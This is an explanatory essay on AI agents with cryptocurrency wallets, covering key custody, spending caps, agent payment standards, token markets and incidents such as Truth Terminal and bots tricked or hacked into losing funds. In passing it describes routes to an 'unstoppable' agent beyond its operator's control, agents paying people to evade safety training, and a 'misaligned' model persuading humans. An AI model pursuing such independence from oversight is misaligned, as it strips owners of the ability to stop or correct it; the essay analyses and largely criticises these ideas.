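# The Case for AI Agents with Their Own Crypto Wallets, and Its Critics

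## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a wallet?

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as searching the web, running code, sending email or using another company's service. Some of these actions cost money. Usually a person attaches a bank card or a company account to cover them, and the bank or company can refuse. Some cryptocurrency projects, including Fetch.ai, Olas and Virtuals Protocol, propose instead that agents hold cryptocurrency and trade with people and each other on public blockchains, where no bank or platform can refuse them. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a language-model bot that posts on the social network X.

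Critics answer that agents can pay by other means, or that letting a program hold money nobody can take back is a bad idea. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what "holding" cryptocurrency involves, which is stranger than holding cash or having a bank balance.

### Keys, addresses and tokens

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party can normally alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), compares it to a bulletin board where new notices go up and old ones stay. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of transactions, which stops anyone from paying the same coin to two people. Their operators earn fees for this work, and on some blockchains they forfeit a deposit if they cheat.

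Money on a blockchain is held at an address, and a payment from an ordinary address must be signed with the matching private key, which is a secret number. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, this number is 64 hexadecimal digits long. Software picks it at random, computes a public key from it, and shortens a scrambled form of the public key into the address. Anyone can check a signature against the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the Ethereum website, people hold keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. A wallet is the software or contract that holds or uses private keys and so controls the funds at an address.

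A program needs only a random number, which any computer can generate, to create a blockchain address, and creating an ordinary account is free. A bank, by contrast, wants to know who its customer is, and a program has no passport. Blockchain access is called permissionless because any person or program can create an address without approval or proof of identity.

The same openness makes mistakes expensive. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the private key a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it has the money, as with a banknote. If an agent signs a payment to a swindler, the payment is final, and no bank can step in. By contrast, a company that gives a program access to its weather data can limit or withdraw that access, and a wrong query costs next to nothing.

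(All of this assumes that the mathematics of the signatures holds. In October 2026 the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that AI might break it within months, and Coinbase's head of cryptography replied that there was no evidence of any weakening, as Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, reports. As of late October nobody had shown a working attack. If one came, the first coins at risk would be those at addresses whose public keys are already visible, which hold about 31% of all bitcoin.)

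An address can also belong to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. A smart contract has no private key. Its code controls the money, and on Ethereum nobody can change that code once it is in place. A contract acts only when a transaction reaches it, and it has to be small, because every computer that validates the blockchain repeats every step of the calculation and users pay for the work. A large language model is far too big to run this way, so the agent's model runs on an ordinary server and only its money is on the blockchain.

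That money takes the form of tokens, tradeable units recorded on a blockchain. Some are memecoins, whose price depends on the attention a joke or trend attracts. For everyday payments, agents mostly use stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The best known are USDC, issued by Circle, and USDT, issued by Tether. Allen and colleagues point out that both companies can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions. So although nobody can refuse an agent an address, Circle can still stop it from spending the USDC held there.

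### One hundred dollars, four ways

Suppose a person sets aside 100 dollars in USDC for an agent to buy data for a research project. Who can move the money depends on where the keys are.

The cautious choice is for the owner to keep the only key. The agent reads the balance and drafts payments, but the owner signs each one, so only the owner can spend the 100 dollars. Ledger, which makes small devices for storing private keys, released a toolkit for this setup in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), the agent can look things up freely, but any sensitive action must be confirmed on the device, so an attacker who takes over the agent's software still cannot move the funds. The agent has a wallet in about the sense that an assistant who fills in cheques for someone else to sign has a bank account. If the owner copies the key onto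 the agent's server for convenience, the agent and anyone who steals the file can also spend everything.

To let the agent pay unattended at less risk, the owner can put the money in a smart-contract wallet and give the agent a separate key with limited powers. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* explains how to do this with Safe's wallets. The owner registers the agent's address with the contract, then sets the token, the amount and how often the allowance renews, for example 10 dollars every 1,440 minutes (one day). When the agent buys something, it signs a transfer, and the contract pays if enough of the day's allowance remains. If the wallet holds 100 dollars, the owner can move all of it at any time, but the agent can move only ten dollars a day. Because the contract enforces the cap outside the language model, someone who tricks the agent into paying out everything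 gets at most ten dollars that day. The owner should still check the wallet now and then, because ten such days would empty it and the allowance doesn't restrict whom the agent pays.

Other smart-contract wallets require a human to co-sign the agent's payments. In an example from Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, the agent and two people have one key each, and any two of the three keys can release a payment. The agent signs a proposal, which appears in a queue in the people's wallet app, where either of them can sign it too or leave it unsigned. The two people can also move all the funds without the agent, so the wallet is the agent's own only in a limited sense. A thief who tricks the agent still needs a person to approve the payment. The drawback is delay, which Safe puts at minutes or hours. This makes the arrangement impractical for very small purchases, since spending 100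 dollars a cent at a time would take 10,000 approvals. Safe also describes a version in which several agents approve each other's payments without a human.

Finally, the owner can give up the key. The agent's program runs and generates its private key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and secrets from the machine's operator. The processor can issue a signed certificate that lets outsiders confirm which code is running. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes a bot of this kind, which a small team released on X in October 2024 with its own Ethereum key. Only the program can then move the 100 dollars. The operator cannot read the key or secretly replace the program with one that sends the operator the money.

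That "only" needs qualifying, because Allen and colleagues stress that these environments protect against hostile software on the same machine but much less well against a person with physical access to the hardware, and that users must also trust the chip's manufacturer. The Nous Research bot's key was in the protected environment, but its language model was not. The program sent its queries to an outside service, OpenRouter, and the builders took the answers on trust. Anyone able to rewrite a model's answers could steer an agent's payments without seeing the key. The builders could also shut down the machine. If an agent's key existed nowhere else, a shutdown would leave the 100 dollars at their address with nobody able to spend them. The team had planned for a milder version of this problem by having the program release the bot's account credentials to them after seven days.

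### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

Companies that sell agent wallets often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and survive by itself. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions. They argue that "autonomous" means one thing to AI researchers and another to blockchain developers, and that a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. They have ties to the industry themselves, since IC3 has industry funding and one of the survey's editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs.

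AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on what it perceives and has learned instead of strictly following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The survey's term for this is intelligence autonomy, and current agents already have a good deal of it. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it has execution autonomy, meaning that outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet adds automation, because it lets the agent pay and trade without a human approving each step. It does not make the model more intelligent or protect the server on which the model runs, so whoever administers that server can still switch the agent off.

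Even automation depends on how the wallet is set up. If the owner signs or co-signs every payment, the agent has a wallet but its payments aren't automated. Automation doesn't require a blockchain either, since programs already operate conventional financial services. Allen and colleagues grant promoters a narrower point, that a blockchain treats a payment from an agent exactly like a payment from a person and is hard to censor. These are properties of the payment system, so people who use it get the same benefit.

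The argument is convincing for a wallet on its own. It applies less well when the key sits in a trusted execution environment, because the operator can no longer alter the program or take its funds, and can only stop it. That gives the agent perhaps half of execution autonomy, which comes from the processor rather than the wallet. Money might help with the other half if the agent could rent a second server out of its operator's reach. The survey calls the result an "unstoppable autonomous agent".

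### The agent economy and the two claims

What an agent can do with 100 dollars also depends on who will accept the money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies markets of AI agents by how "permeable" they are, meaning how much events inside them can affect the human economy and vice versa. In a fully permeable agent economy, money and goods exchange freely with those that people use. The paper observes that if such an economy develops without a plan, the agents are simply taking part in the human economy. A completely sealed economy would be useless, since its agents could buy nothing from anyone outside it.

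Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to be connected to the human one by default, and would prefer some insulation. They worry that a crash among agents could spill over into the human economy, much as automated trading apparently drove share prices into a sudden collapse before people could react in the "flash crash" of 2010. One remedy they discuss is a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Dollar stablecoins instead connect the two economies from the start, because agents and people use the same money.

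Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, makes software for "autonomous economic agents", which find each other, negotiate (over a parking space, for instance) and pay in the company's token, FET. Humayun Sheikh is its founder and chief executive. The company sold FET to the public in February 2019 through the exchange Binance.

Olas, formerly Autonolas, began in 2021 with about fifty founding members. Olas' *Co-own AI* presents its two main products: Pearl, an app store through which people run agents they own, and the Mech Marketplace, where businesses hire out agents for cryptocurrency.

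Virtuals Protocol is a platform for agents that sell services and trade on blockchains. Each agent has a token that investors can buy. *Virtuals*, a short profile on the Ethereum website, describes this as a way to raise capital and align the interests of creators, investors and agents.

In the Olas version, a person owns the agent, and in the Virtuals version, investors buy a stake in how well it does. Neither is quite the same as an agent that owns things, but arguments for agent wallets often conflate these ideas. The more modest claim is that agents can usefully pay with cryptocurrency. This requires only a capped allowance and leaves a person in charge, and it should be judged by whether the payments are cheaper, faster or more widely available than the alternatives.

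The strong claim is that agents should be independent owners in an open economy, with money that no person can take from them and no bank or platform can refuse. This requires something like the key that no operator can read, a fully connected economy to spend in, and a view of what ownership is. Nous Research proposes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that standard, a thief with a stolen key owns the coins, but most people and courts wouldn't call that ownership. Whoever controls the key can move the money, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should control it, and neither would any number of successful payments from a capped allowance.

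## Why do these projects want agents to trade on open blockchains?

There are five arguments for open blockchains, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Two are about paperwork and fees. The others are about who should own AI, who may run a market, and what kind of rules software will obey. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) combines several of them to propose that agents become "economic peers" of humans. The paper is a blueprint and reports no experiments, so its case depends on the arguments alone.

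### Banks want a legal person

Banks ask for identity papers that no agent has, and card networks ask for a tax number from anyone who sells through them. Xu adds that an agent with a shell company still depends on people, because the company needs human directors or beneficiaries. On a blockchain, an agent can trade as soon as it starts running, without identity papers, a tax number or a company.

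But agents can already pay through their owners' cards and accounts, with the owner as the legal person. The bank's rule shuts out only an agent that has no owner, or whose owner would rather not be involved. The argument therefore only weakly supports the modest claim, and it supports the strong claim only if we already accept that there should be agents without owners. Xu replies that agents which depend on people "remain tools rather than participants", which is true but gives no reason to want participants. Xu's better reply is that people can't supervise millions of agents by hand. But they don't have to if each agent has a capped allowance.

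If an agent using its owner's account misreads a request and buys the wrong thing, the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the payment company can each blame another. The documentation of AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, warns that banks may hesitate to approve such purchases until somebody settles who is liable. A blockchain payment doesn't need a bank's approval, but that doesn't settle who bears the loss, and the buyer can no longer ask a bank to reverse the charge.

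### Payments too small for cards

The rules that browsers and websites use to communicate have long included a code, 402, meaning "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. Allen and colleagues argue that people found it tiring to decide whether each article was worth a few cents, so websites relied on advertising instead. An agent can make thousands of such decisions under a policy that its owner sets once.

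The payment standard x402 uses the old code. Suppose an agent requests a weather record that costs one cent. The website's server replies with code 402, the price, the token it accepts and the blockchain it uses. The agent's wallet signs a payment for one cent in USDC and sends the request again with the signed payment attached. The server could check the payment against the blockchain itself, but it usually leaves this to a company called a facilitator. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs a facilitator, sets out the next steps for sellers. The facilitator first confirms that the payment is valid. The server then prepares the record and asks the facilitator to settle the payment by submitting it to the blockchain. Once the money has moved, the server sends the record. According to Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, the facilitator never holds the funds and only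 passes on what the agent has already signed.

The seller would lose money on the same one-cent purchase if the buyer paid by card, since Xu puts the usual card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage. Coinbase charges sellers nothing for the first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that, which is 10% of a one-cent sale.

The blockchain also charges a fee, which varies a great deal. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of tampering with an agent's public rating, which is roughly the network's charge for recording an entry. Between late January and mid-May 2026, the median was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, a cheaper network linked to it. A payment is a different kind of entry, so these figures are only a rough guide. If the network fee comes on top of Coinbase's, a one-cent sale on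 Base probably costs about 0.37 cents to process. On Ethereum, the network fee would probably be several times the sale price.

This comparison overstates cryptocurrency's advantage, because a sensible buyer would prepay instead of putting each one-cent purchase on a card. If an owner adds ten dollars to an account with the weather site, and the card company takes 30 cents plus 3%, the fees come to 60 cents. Spread over 1,000 purchases, that's 0.06 cents each, which is less than Coinbase's standard charge. Circle, the issuer of USDC, similarly groups very small x402 payments, works out who owes what overall, and pays the network fee once per batch.

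Prepayment is impractical for an agent that buys once from each of a thousand sites it has never visited. Somebody would have to open a thousand accounts or find one intermediary that all the sites use. With x402, the agent needs only a funded wallet. The size of this advantage depends on how many tiny purchases agents need to make from unfamiliar sellers.

### Who should own the agents

Olas has a political reason for its design. It fears that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will build the agents everyone relies on, leaving the best AI "owned by the few and rented by the many". In a whitepaper summary, the project, then called Autonolas, promised AI "co-owned by collectives of humans" and not controlled by "mega-corporations".

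The Autonolas design divides control of an agent among several operators, who each run a copy of its program on ordinary computers. The copies must agree through a consensus procedure before the service acts. A registry on the blockchain lists reusable pieces of code, and developers earn rewards based on how useful their code proves. An investment club could use such a service to manage its treasury without trusting one member's server. Pearl, the newer app, is simpler because each user runs an agent on a laptop and keeps what it earns.

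People who share ownership need a way to make decisions. Holders of the project's token, OLAS, get votes by locking up their tokens, and they get more votes if they lock up more tokens or lock them for longer. A group of trusted signers can bypass the vote in some cases, for instance to close a security hole quickly. Virtuals spreads ownership by selling tokens in agents. According to the description reposted as Implexa's *virtuals-protocol-acp*, the Virtuals toolkit also lets an agent launch its own token.

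Allen and colleagues call voting by token holdings "inherently plutocratic". Someone with 10,000 tokens outvotes 99 people with 100 tokens each. One remedy, quadratic voting, counts the square root of each holding, which gives the large holder 100 votes and the 99 small holders a total of 990. But blockchain addresses are free, so the large holder can divide the tokens equally among 100 addresses, get ten votes from each, and win by 1,000 to 990. To prevent this, somebody has to check that each address belongs to a different person, and permissionless systems are designed to work without such checks.

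Open access hasn't reliably spread ownership either. Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a public directory of agents, and found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base. Platforms that register agents in bulk account for part of this. On a third network, BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% owned only 12.1%, though one person can hold many wallets.

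Olas could answer that customers of a large AI company get no vote, and that Pearl users don't need one to control an agent on their own laptops. This is a good argument for owning the agent's software, but it is weaker if the agent sends hard questions to a model owned by one of the companies Olas worries about, because that company can still raise the price or refuse the customer.

### Markets without a gatekeeper

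A marketplace such as an app store can turn a seller away. Allen and colleagues observe that marketplaces and brokers exist because it is difficult to find strangers to trade with and to trust them, so agents that could do both for themselves would have less need of these intermediaries.

Fetch.ai's agents find each other through the Almanac, a directory kept by a smart contract on the company's own blockchain. An agent enters its address, where to reach it and which kinds of message it understands, then signs the entry with its key. The entry lapses unless the agent renews it regularly, so agents that have stopped running drop out of the directory. Another agent can look up the entry and make contact directly. It can use the signature to check who made the entry, but not whether the agent does its job well.

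Virtuals tries to organise the whole job. It launched its Agent Commerce Protocol in February 2025, after a crowd of do-everything agents had disappointed users and most of their tokens had collapsed. As Eren (2025), in *Virtuals Protocol ACP*, explains, the company now wants specialists that hire each other. Suppose an agent that writes a newsletter needs an illustration and has five dollars to spend:

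1. **Request.** It searches a registry of agents, their skills and their rates, and approaches an illustrator.
2. **Negotiation.** The two agents agree on the price, the deadline and what counts as acceptable work, and sign the terms on the blockchain.
3. **Escrow.** The newsletter agent pays five dollars into a smart contract, which holds the money for both sides.
4. **Delivery.** The illustrator submits the picture.
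5. **Evaluation.** A third agent, the evaluator, compares the picture with the terms. If it approves, the contract pays the illustrator, and the evaluator earns a percentage.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard written partly by people at Virtuals, proposes exact rules for the money. Once the illustrator has submitted the work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it, so the client can't change its mind and take back the five dollars. But the client may appoint itself as evaluator, and then the illustrator still has to rely on the client's honesty. An evaluator that does nothing also favours the client, because the contract allows a full refund after the deadline even if the picture arrived on time. Eren notes that each completed deal adds to a paid evaluator's reputation, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful work.

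Agents that trade on open blockchains need to know whom to trust, and *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) tries to solve this problem with three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects ratings from clients. The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as a second party running the job again. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account promoted the standard as a way for AI services to "interoperate without gatekeepers".

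The registries record what agents and their clients claim. According to Ethereum's text of the standard, it cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are "non-malicious". Xiong and colleagues collected more than 170,000 registrations up to 13 May 2026 and found that only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and at least one working service address.

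The ratings were worse. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can create a second address for free and rate from there. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. When they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because one reviewer may score reliability and another speed, on different scales. The validation registry, which comes closest to testing whether an agent can do what it advertises, wasn't running on any of the three networks.

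De Rossi and colleagues expected some of this. They plan for specialist services to emerge that vet reviewers, and for users to count only the ratings they have reason to believe. That could work, but Allen and colleagues point out that practical fixes for reputation systems tend to create trusted authorities, which the design was meant to avoid. Payments have moved in the same direction. Coinbase's facilitator declines x402 payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. The market therefore still has gatekeepers, though they are weaker than an app store because sellers can switch to another facilitator or do without one, and users can switch to another rating service.

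### Rules that code can enforce

People follow many unwritten rules. Allen and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who know without special training that an invented citation will ruin an argument, while an AI lawyer has to be trained to know this. Ordinary contracts leave gaps because they rely on this shared understanding, and a court or a platform steps in when the parties disagree about one. Xu adds that nobody can shame an agent into keeping a promise or put it in prison.

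Blockchain developers have spent years building systems that work even among strangers who may cheat. They use cryptography to make some kinds of cheating impossible, and deposits that cheaters forfeit to make other kinds expensive. Proponents argue that if agents take rules literally, they should trade on systems that enforce rules exactly as written.

A spending cap in a smart contract binds any agent, however it reasons, but the threat of losing a deposit deters only an agent that acts to avoid losing money. Allen and colleagues suggest borrowing these incentives for systems whose designers make the agents rational. A language model that has misunderstood its task or been tricked by a swindler may not take the penalty into account.

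Code also enforces only what somebody can specify. A contract can check that five dollars arrived before Friday, but not that an illustration is charming or that a research summary left out nothing important. ERC-8183 lets the evaluator decide such questions, so the transaction depends on judgement again. For some jobs the evaluator can be another smart contract that checks a mathematical proof. For most it will be a person or a language model, and language models' unreliable grasp of unwritten norms is what made enforced code attractive to begin with.

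In a case raised in the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, an evaluator approved a job after finding that it had too little confidence to judge it. A human referee would have said "I don't know" without needing a rule that allowed it. One commenter pointed out that the protocol gives evaluators no way to say they cannot assess the work, and asked whether they should be able to abstain.

Physical work is harder still to verify. Xu asks how a blockchain could confirm that an agent repaired a machine or delivered a parcel, and lists this as an unsolved problem. Enforced code works best for limiting how much an agent may spend and how often, and those limits are just as useful to an owner who wants to stay in charge.

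### Agents as "economic peers"

Xu wants agents to do much more than pay for weather records. An agent would create its own identity, earn money, rent processors, buy electricity, hire other agents, and put up its reputation as collateral for loans. Groups of agents would vote on how to run the networks they use. Xu thinks this whole economy depends on agents being free from human intermediaries.

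Together, the proposal's safeguards would bring back most of the people the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. Xu suggests contracts that would let an agent buy computing power but not human labour, since an agent with money could pay people to do what its safety training forbids. Large payments would need several approvals. Auditors would certify agents before they could enter some markets, and designated safety bodies could halt a dangerous agent's transactions. A human sponsor would at first be liable for any damage, with insurance and deposits gradually taking over. These precautions are sensible, but they would make the agent a closely supervised business tool.

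It is also unclear why an agent treated as a peer would want property. Xu says that machines lack intrinsic motivation and that somebody else has to give them their goals. If so, an agent's wealth serves whoever set its goals, and it would be simpler to call that person the owner.

Allen and colleagues make only the modest claim, which they think is promising. Cryptocurrency payments can have low fees and don't require a human account holder, but the industry has mostly shown that agents can pay this way and has not yet measured whether they do better than they would with a centralised service. The neutrality and censorship resistance that the survey attributes to blockchains matter most when someone might want to block a payment. An agent that pays in USDC through Coinbase gets less of both, since Circle can freeze the tokens and Coinbase can decline the transaction.

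Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also finds more promise in agents that use markets than in agents that stand alone. In his January 2024 essay, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, he wrote that the most workable way to combine the two technologies is to make AI a "player" in a system, provided that the rewards ultimately come from human input. Trading bots already fit this description. He also thought AIs could make very small prediction markets worthwhile, because they will research a question for a reward too small to interest a person. He was much warier of letting an AI act as the system's rules, since attackers can learn to fool the model. In a later post on X, about AI in general, he described independent, self-replicating artificial life as AI done wrong, and tools that strengthen the human mind as AI done right.

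## What have agents with wallets and tokens done so far?

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with a wallet, became rich from a memecoin that somebody else made. Since then, investors have traded tokens in many other agents, and programs have made about 200 million small payments through x402. Only a small part of this activity is agents paying for useful services.

### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, created the bot Truth Terminal in 2024. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he further trained Llama 70b, an openly available language model, on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The bot had limited freedom to post on X, where it wrote about how ideas spread and an invented religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture that people once tricked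 each other into opening. Ayrey told the BBC's Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, that the bot "claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things", and it had also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot Truth Terminal a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. The Daily Dot quoted a conversation in which Truth Terminal then listed its goals, which included getting more computing power, planting forests, and launching a token to raise $5 million.

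The bot never launched that token, but in October 2024 an anonymous developer created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin named after the bot's religion, and the bot endorsed it on X. Traders rushed to buy it. GOAT soon had a market value of $150 million, and the bot's wallet held about $300,000 worth. The market value passed $1 billion in November, then fell by more than 90% over the following year. These values are the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the price would have collapsed long before anyone could sell them all.

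Andy Ayrey managed the bot's wallet and filtered its posts, though people often tell this as the story of an AI that made itself rich. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, for instance, describes a chatbot that runs its own account "without human involvement". Ayrey told people online that he watched the bot in real time to reinforce its learning. He had the log-ins to its X account, though he said he didn't write its posts and had deleted only two, both containing the Goatse image. Andreessen supplied the first money, a stranger made the token, and traders set the price. The bot's writing clearly had an effect, but its position was more like that of a celebrity with a manager than that of an independent owner.

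Ayrey sees the episode as a warning. In an October 2024 post quoted by IQ.wiki, he described a "maladaptive meme virus" that arose from two AIs talking to each other and spread to a language model. He said this "misaligned language model", one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, then persuaded a human. If he is right, the bot's influence came from its audience and didn't require control of a private key. A wallet adds to the danger because it gives the audience something to gain from going along with the bot.

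Ayrey nevertheless plans a foundation, a legal body run by people, to hold the bot's assets. This would solve the ownership problem in the ordinary way, whereas Xu's proposal for agents as "economic peers" was meant to make such bodies unnecessary.

### Tokens in agents

A token in an agent resembles a share in a very small company, except that it may have no product behind it and the agent mostly posts on social media. Whoever controls the posts can buy tokens before the agent promotes them and sell afterwards. The blockchain records both trades, but outsiders can't tell who made them unless somebody connects an address to a person.

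Virtuals Protocol's own token reached about five dollars at the start of January 2025 and had fallen by roughly 90% by April. The tokens of most of its early agents also collapsed.

Speculators also used x402, which its designers meant for buying things like data. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* attributes much of the early surge in payments to a memecoin called PING. The blockchain analytics company TRM Labs likewise found that speculation dominated x402 in late 2025, and that much of it looked like people buying newly issued memecoins.

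Virtuals responds that tokens raise money for developers, and that its agents should now earn money by doing specialised jobs for each other. A falling token price doesn't prove that an agent is useless. But if the tokens are meant to finance useful work, they should be judged by how much customers pay for that work.

### A theft and a mistaken gift

AIXBT, an agent on Virtuals that posts about cryptocurrency markets, lost about 100,000 dollars in ether, Ethereum's own currency, in March 2025. According to its developer, a thief broke into the control panel and queued two replies that ordered the transfer, though it looked at first as though someone had talked the model into paying. A model more resistant to manipulation would therefore not have prevented the theft, but a spending cap in the wallet would have limited it.

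In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde gave away a large holding of LOBSTAR, a memecoin associated with it, after a stranger on X asked for a small sum, supposedly to pay for a relative's medical treatment. Reports valued the tokens at up to 450,000 dollars, but the stranger reportedly got only about 40,000 dollars for them because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. A cap on how much the bot could send would also have helped in this case, provided it covered the memecoin as well as the bot's ordinary spending money.

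### Why the payment counts differ

Public blockchains show every x402 payment, but published counts differ. *Who's Actually Paying?*, by Hodge (2026) for TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments between May 2025 and early September 2026, worth 52.7 million dollars in total, or about 26 cents each. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* that Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, counted about 138.5 million by the end of September.

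The gap exists mainly because Chainalysis counted payments only on Base, while TRM also included Solana and Polygon. Two academic studies help check this. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million payments on Base and 49.5 million on Solana up to 23 June 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found another 11.6 million on Base in the 30 days to early August.

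| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | 44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | 9.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | 0.64 million |
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | 52.7 million |
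| Chainalysis (Ishtiaque) | Base | to the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | |

Solana accounts for most but not all of the difference. The two academic counts for Base total 148.3 million by early August, almost ten million more than Chainalysis found by the end of September, so Chainalysis must leave out some payments that the academics include. According to crypto.news, Chainalysis based an earlier count, in June, on wallets that had interacted with x402. The academics instead started from the companies that submit the payments.

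Such choices matter because blockchains don't label payments as x402. The website's request for payment and the agent's reply happen off the blockchain, which records only a signed transfer of USDC. Ling and colleagues count a transfer on Base if it carries the right kind of signed authorisation and a known facilitator submitted it. Dropping the second condition would raise the number of payments by less than 3%, but would raise their value from $44 million to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such a payment would instead give a value of $42 billion.

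Bitquery, another analytics company, used a broad count and got 2.6 billion dollars for August 2026 alone. Most of that came from a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Agents on Base and Polygon moved about 57,000 dollars in the same month.

### Payments that go round in circles

Even a perfect count would not show how many customers there are, because one person can control both the buyer's wallet and the seller's. The facilitator usually pays the network fee, so sending money to oneself costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments on Base incurred about $356,000 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

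One example is the operator lnpay. A single address put in 10,000 dollars and supplied 337 wallets with 40 or 50 dollars each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address, worth about 416,000 dollars in total, and 98% of that money went back to the address that had funded them, where it could be sent out again. In a simpler case, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, about a fifth of the total on Base. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025.

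Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their money and where sellers sent the money they received, then sorted the payments by what the tracing could prove. They found that 21% were fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or never left a closed group. Another 64% passed between wallets in one linked group. The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

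The middle category is the hardest to interpret. A company that holds wallets for thousands of real customers would also fund them all from one account, so some of those payments could reflect real purchases. The study therefore gives a range for independent trade on Base, from 188,000 dollars to 20.3 million dollars. The lower figure counts only payments to services listed in the main public catalogue from payers with no visible link to them. The upper figure, 46% of the total value, includes every payment that was not provably fictitious.

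The catalogue suggests that the truth is towards the lower end. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 services on Base, but these shared only 811 receiving addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more. The median lifetime income of the 624 was $3.96. Some sellers may do business outside the catalogue, but new customers would have trouble finding them, and x402 was supposed to improve on prepaid accounts by making sellers easy for strangers to find.

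### Which of the payers are AI agents?

Even when the buyer and seller are unrelated, the buyer may be an ordinary script that fetches the same record every hour. TRM therefore applied two sets of tests. It first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million.

TRM then looked for behaviour typical of agents. Under its permissive test, payers counted as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required months of such payments, and either a listing in the ERC-8004 directory or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining money came from agents, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars over 16 months. TRM puts recent agent spending at only 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month.

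These tests could be too strict. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys one company's weather data at a fixed price every day would look like a script. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* reports that Noah Levine, a partner at Andreessen's firm, arrived at a much higher figure of $1.6 million in a 30-day period after removing trades that people made with themselves. But Levine was correcting an earlier claim of $24 million, and removing those trades doesn't separate agents from scripts.

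The distinction between agents and scripts matters little for the modest claim. If a simple program can buy data from a stranger for a cent, so can a language model, and the payment system works. The strong claim needs evidence of agents that decide for themselves what to buy and support themselves from what they earn, and a count of payments can't provide it.

Chainalysis is more optimistic about its data. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that new wallets have become much quicker to spend. In late 2025 the median wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything, but by the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received more money within 30 days, compared with 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work instead of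 trying the system once. That may be true of some developers, but lnpay's wallets would also have spent quickly and received more money.

Chainalysis also found that more than 87% of payments were for less than ten cents, which fits the argument that cards are too expensive for tiny purchases. But payments above one dollar made up 95% of the value in June, according to crypto.news. Card fees are still high relative to a two-dollar purchase, but they are a much weaker reason to switch from cards when the purchase is 50 dollars.

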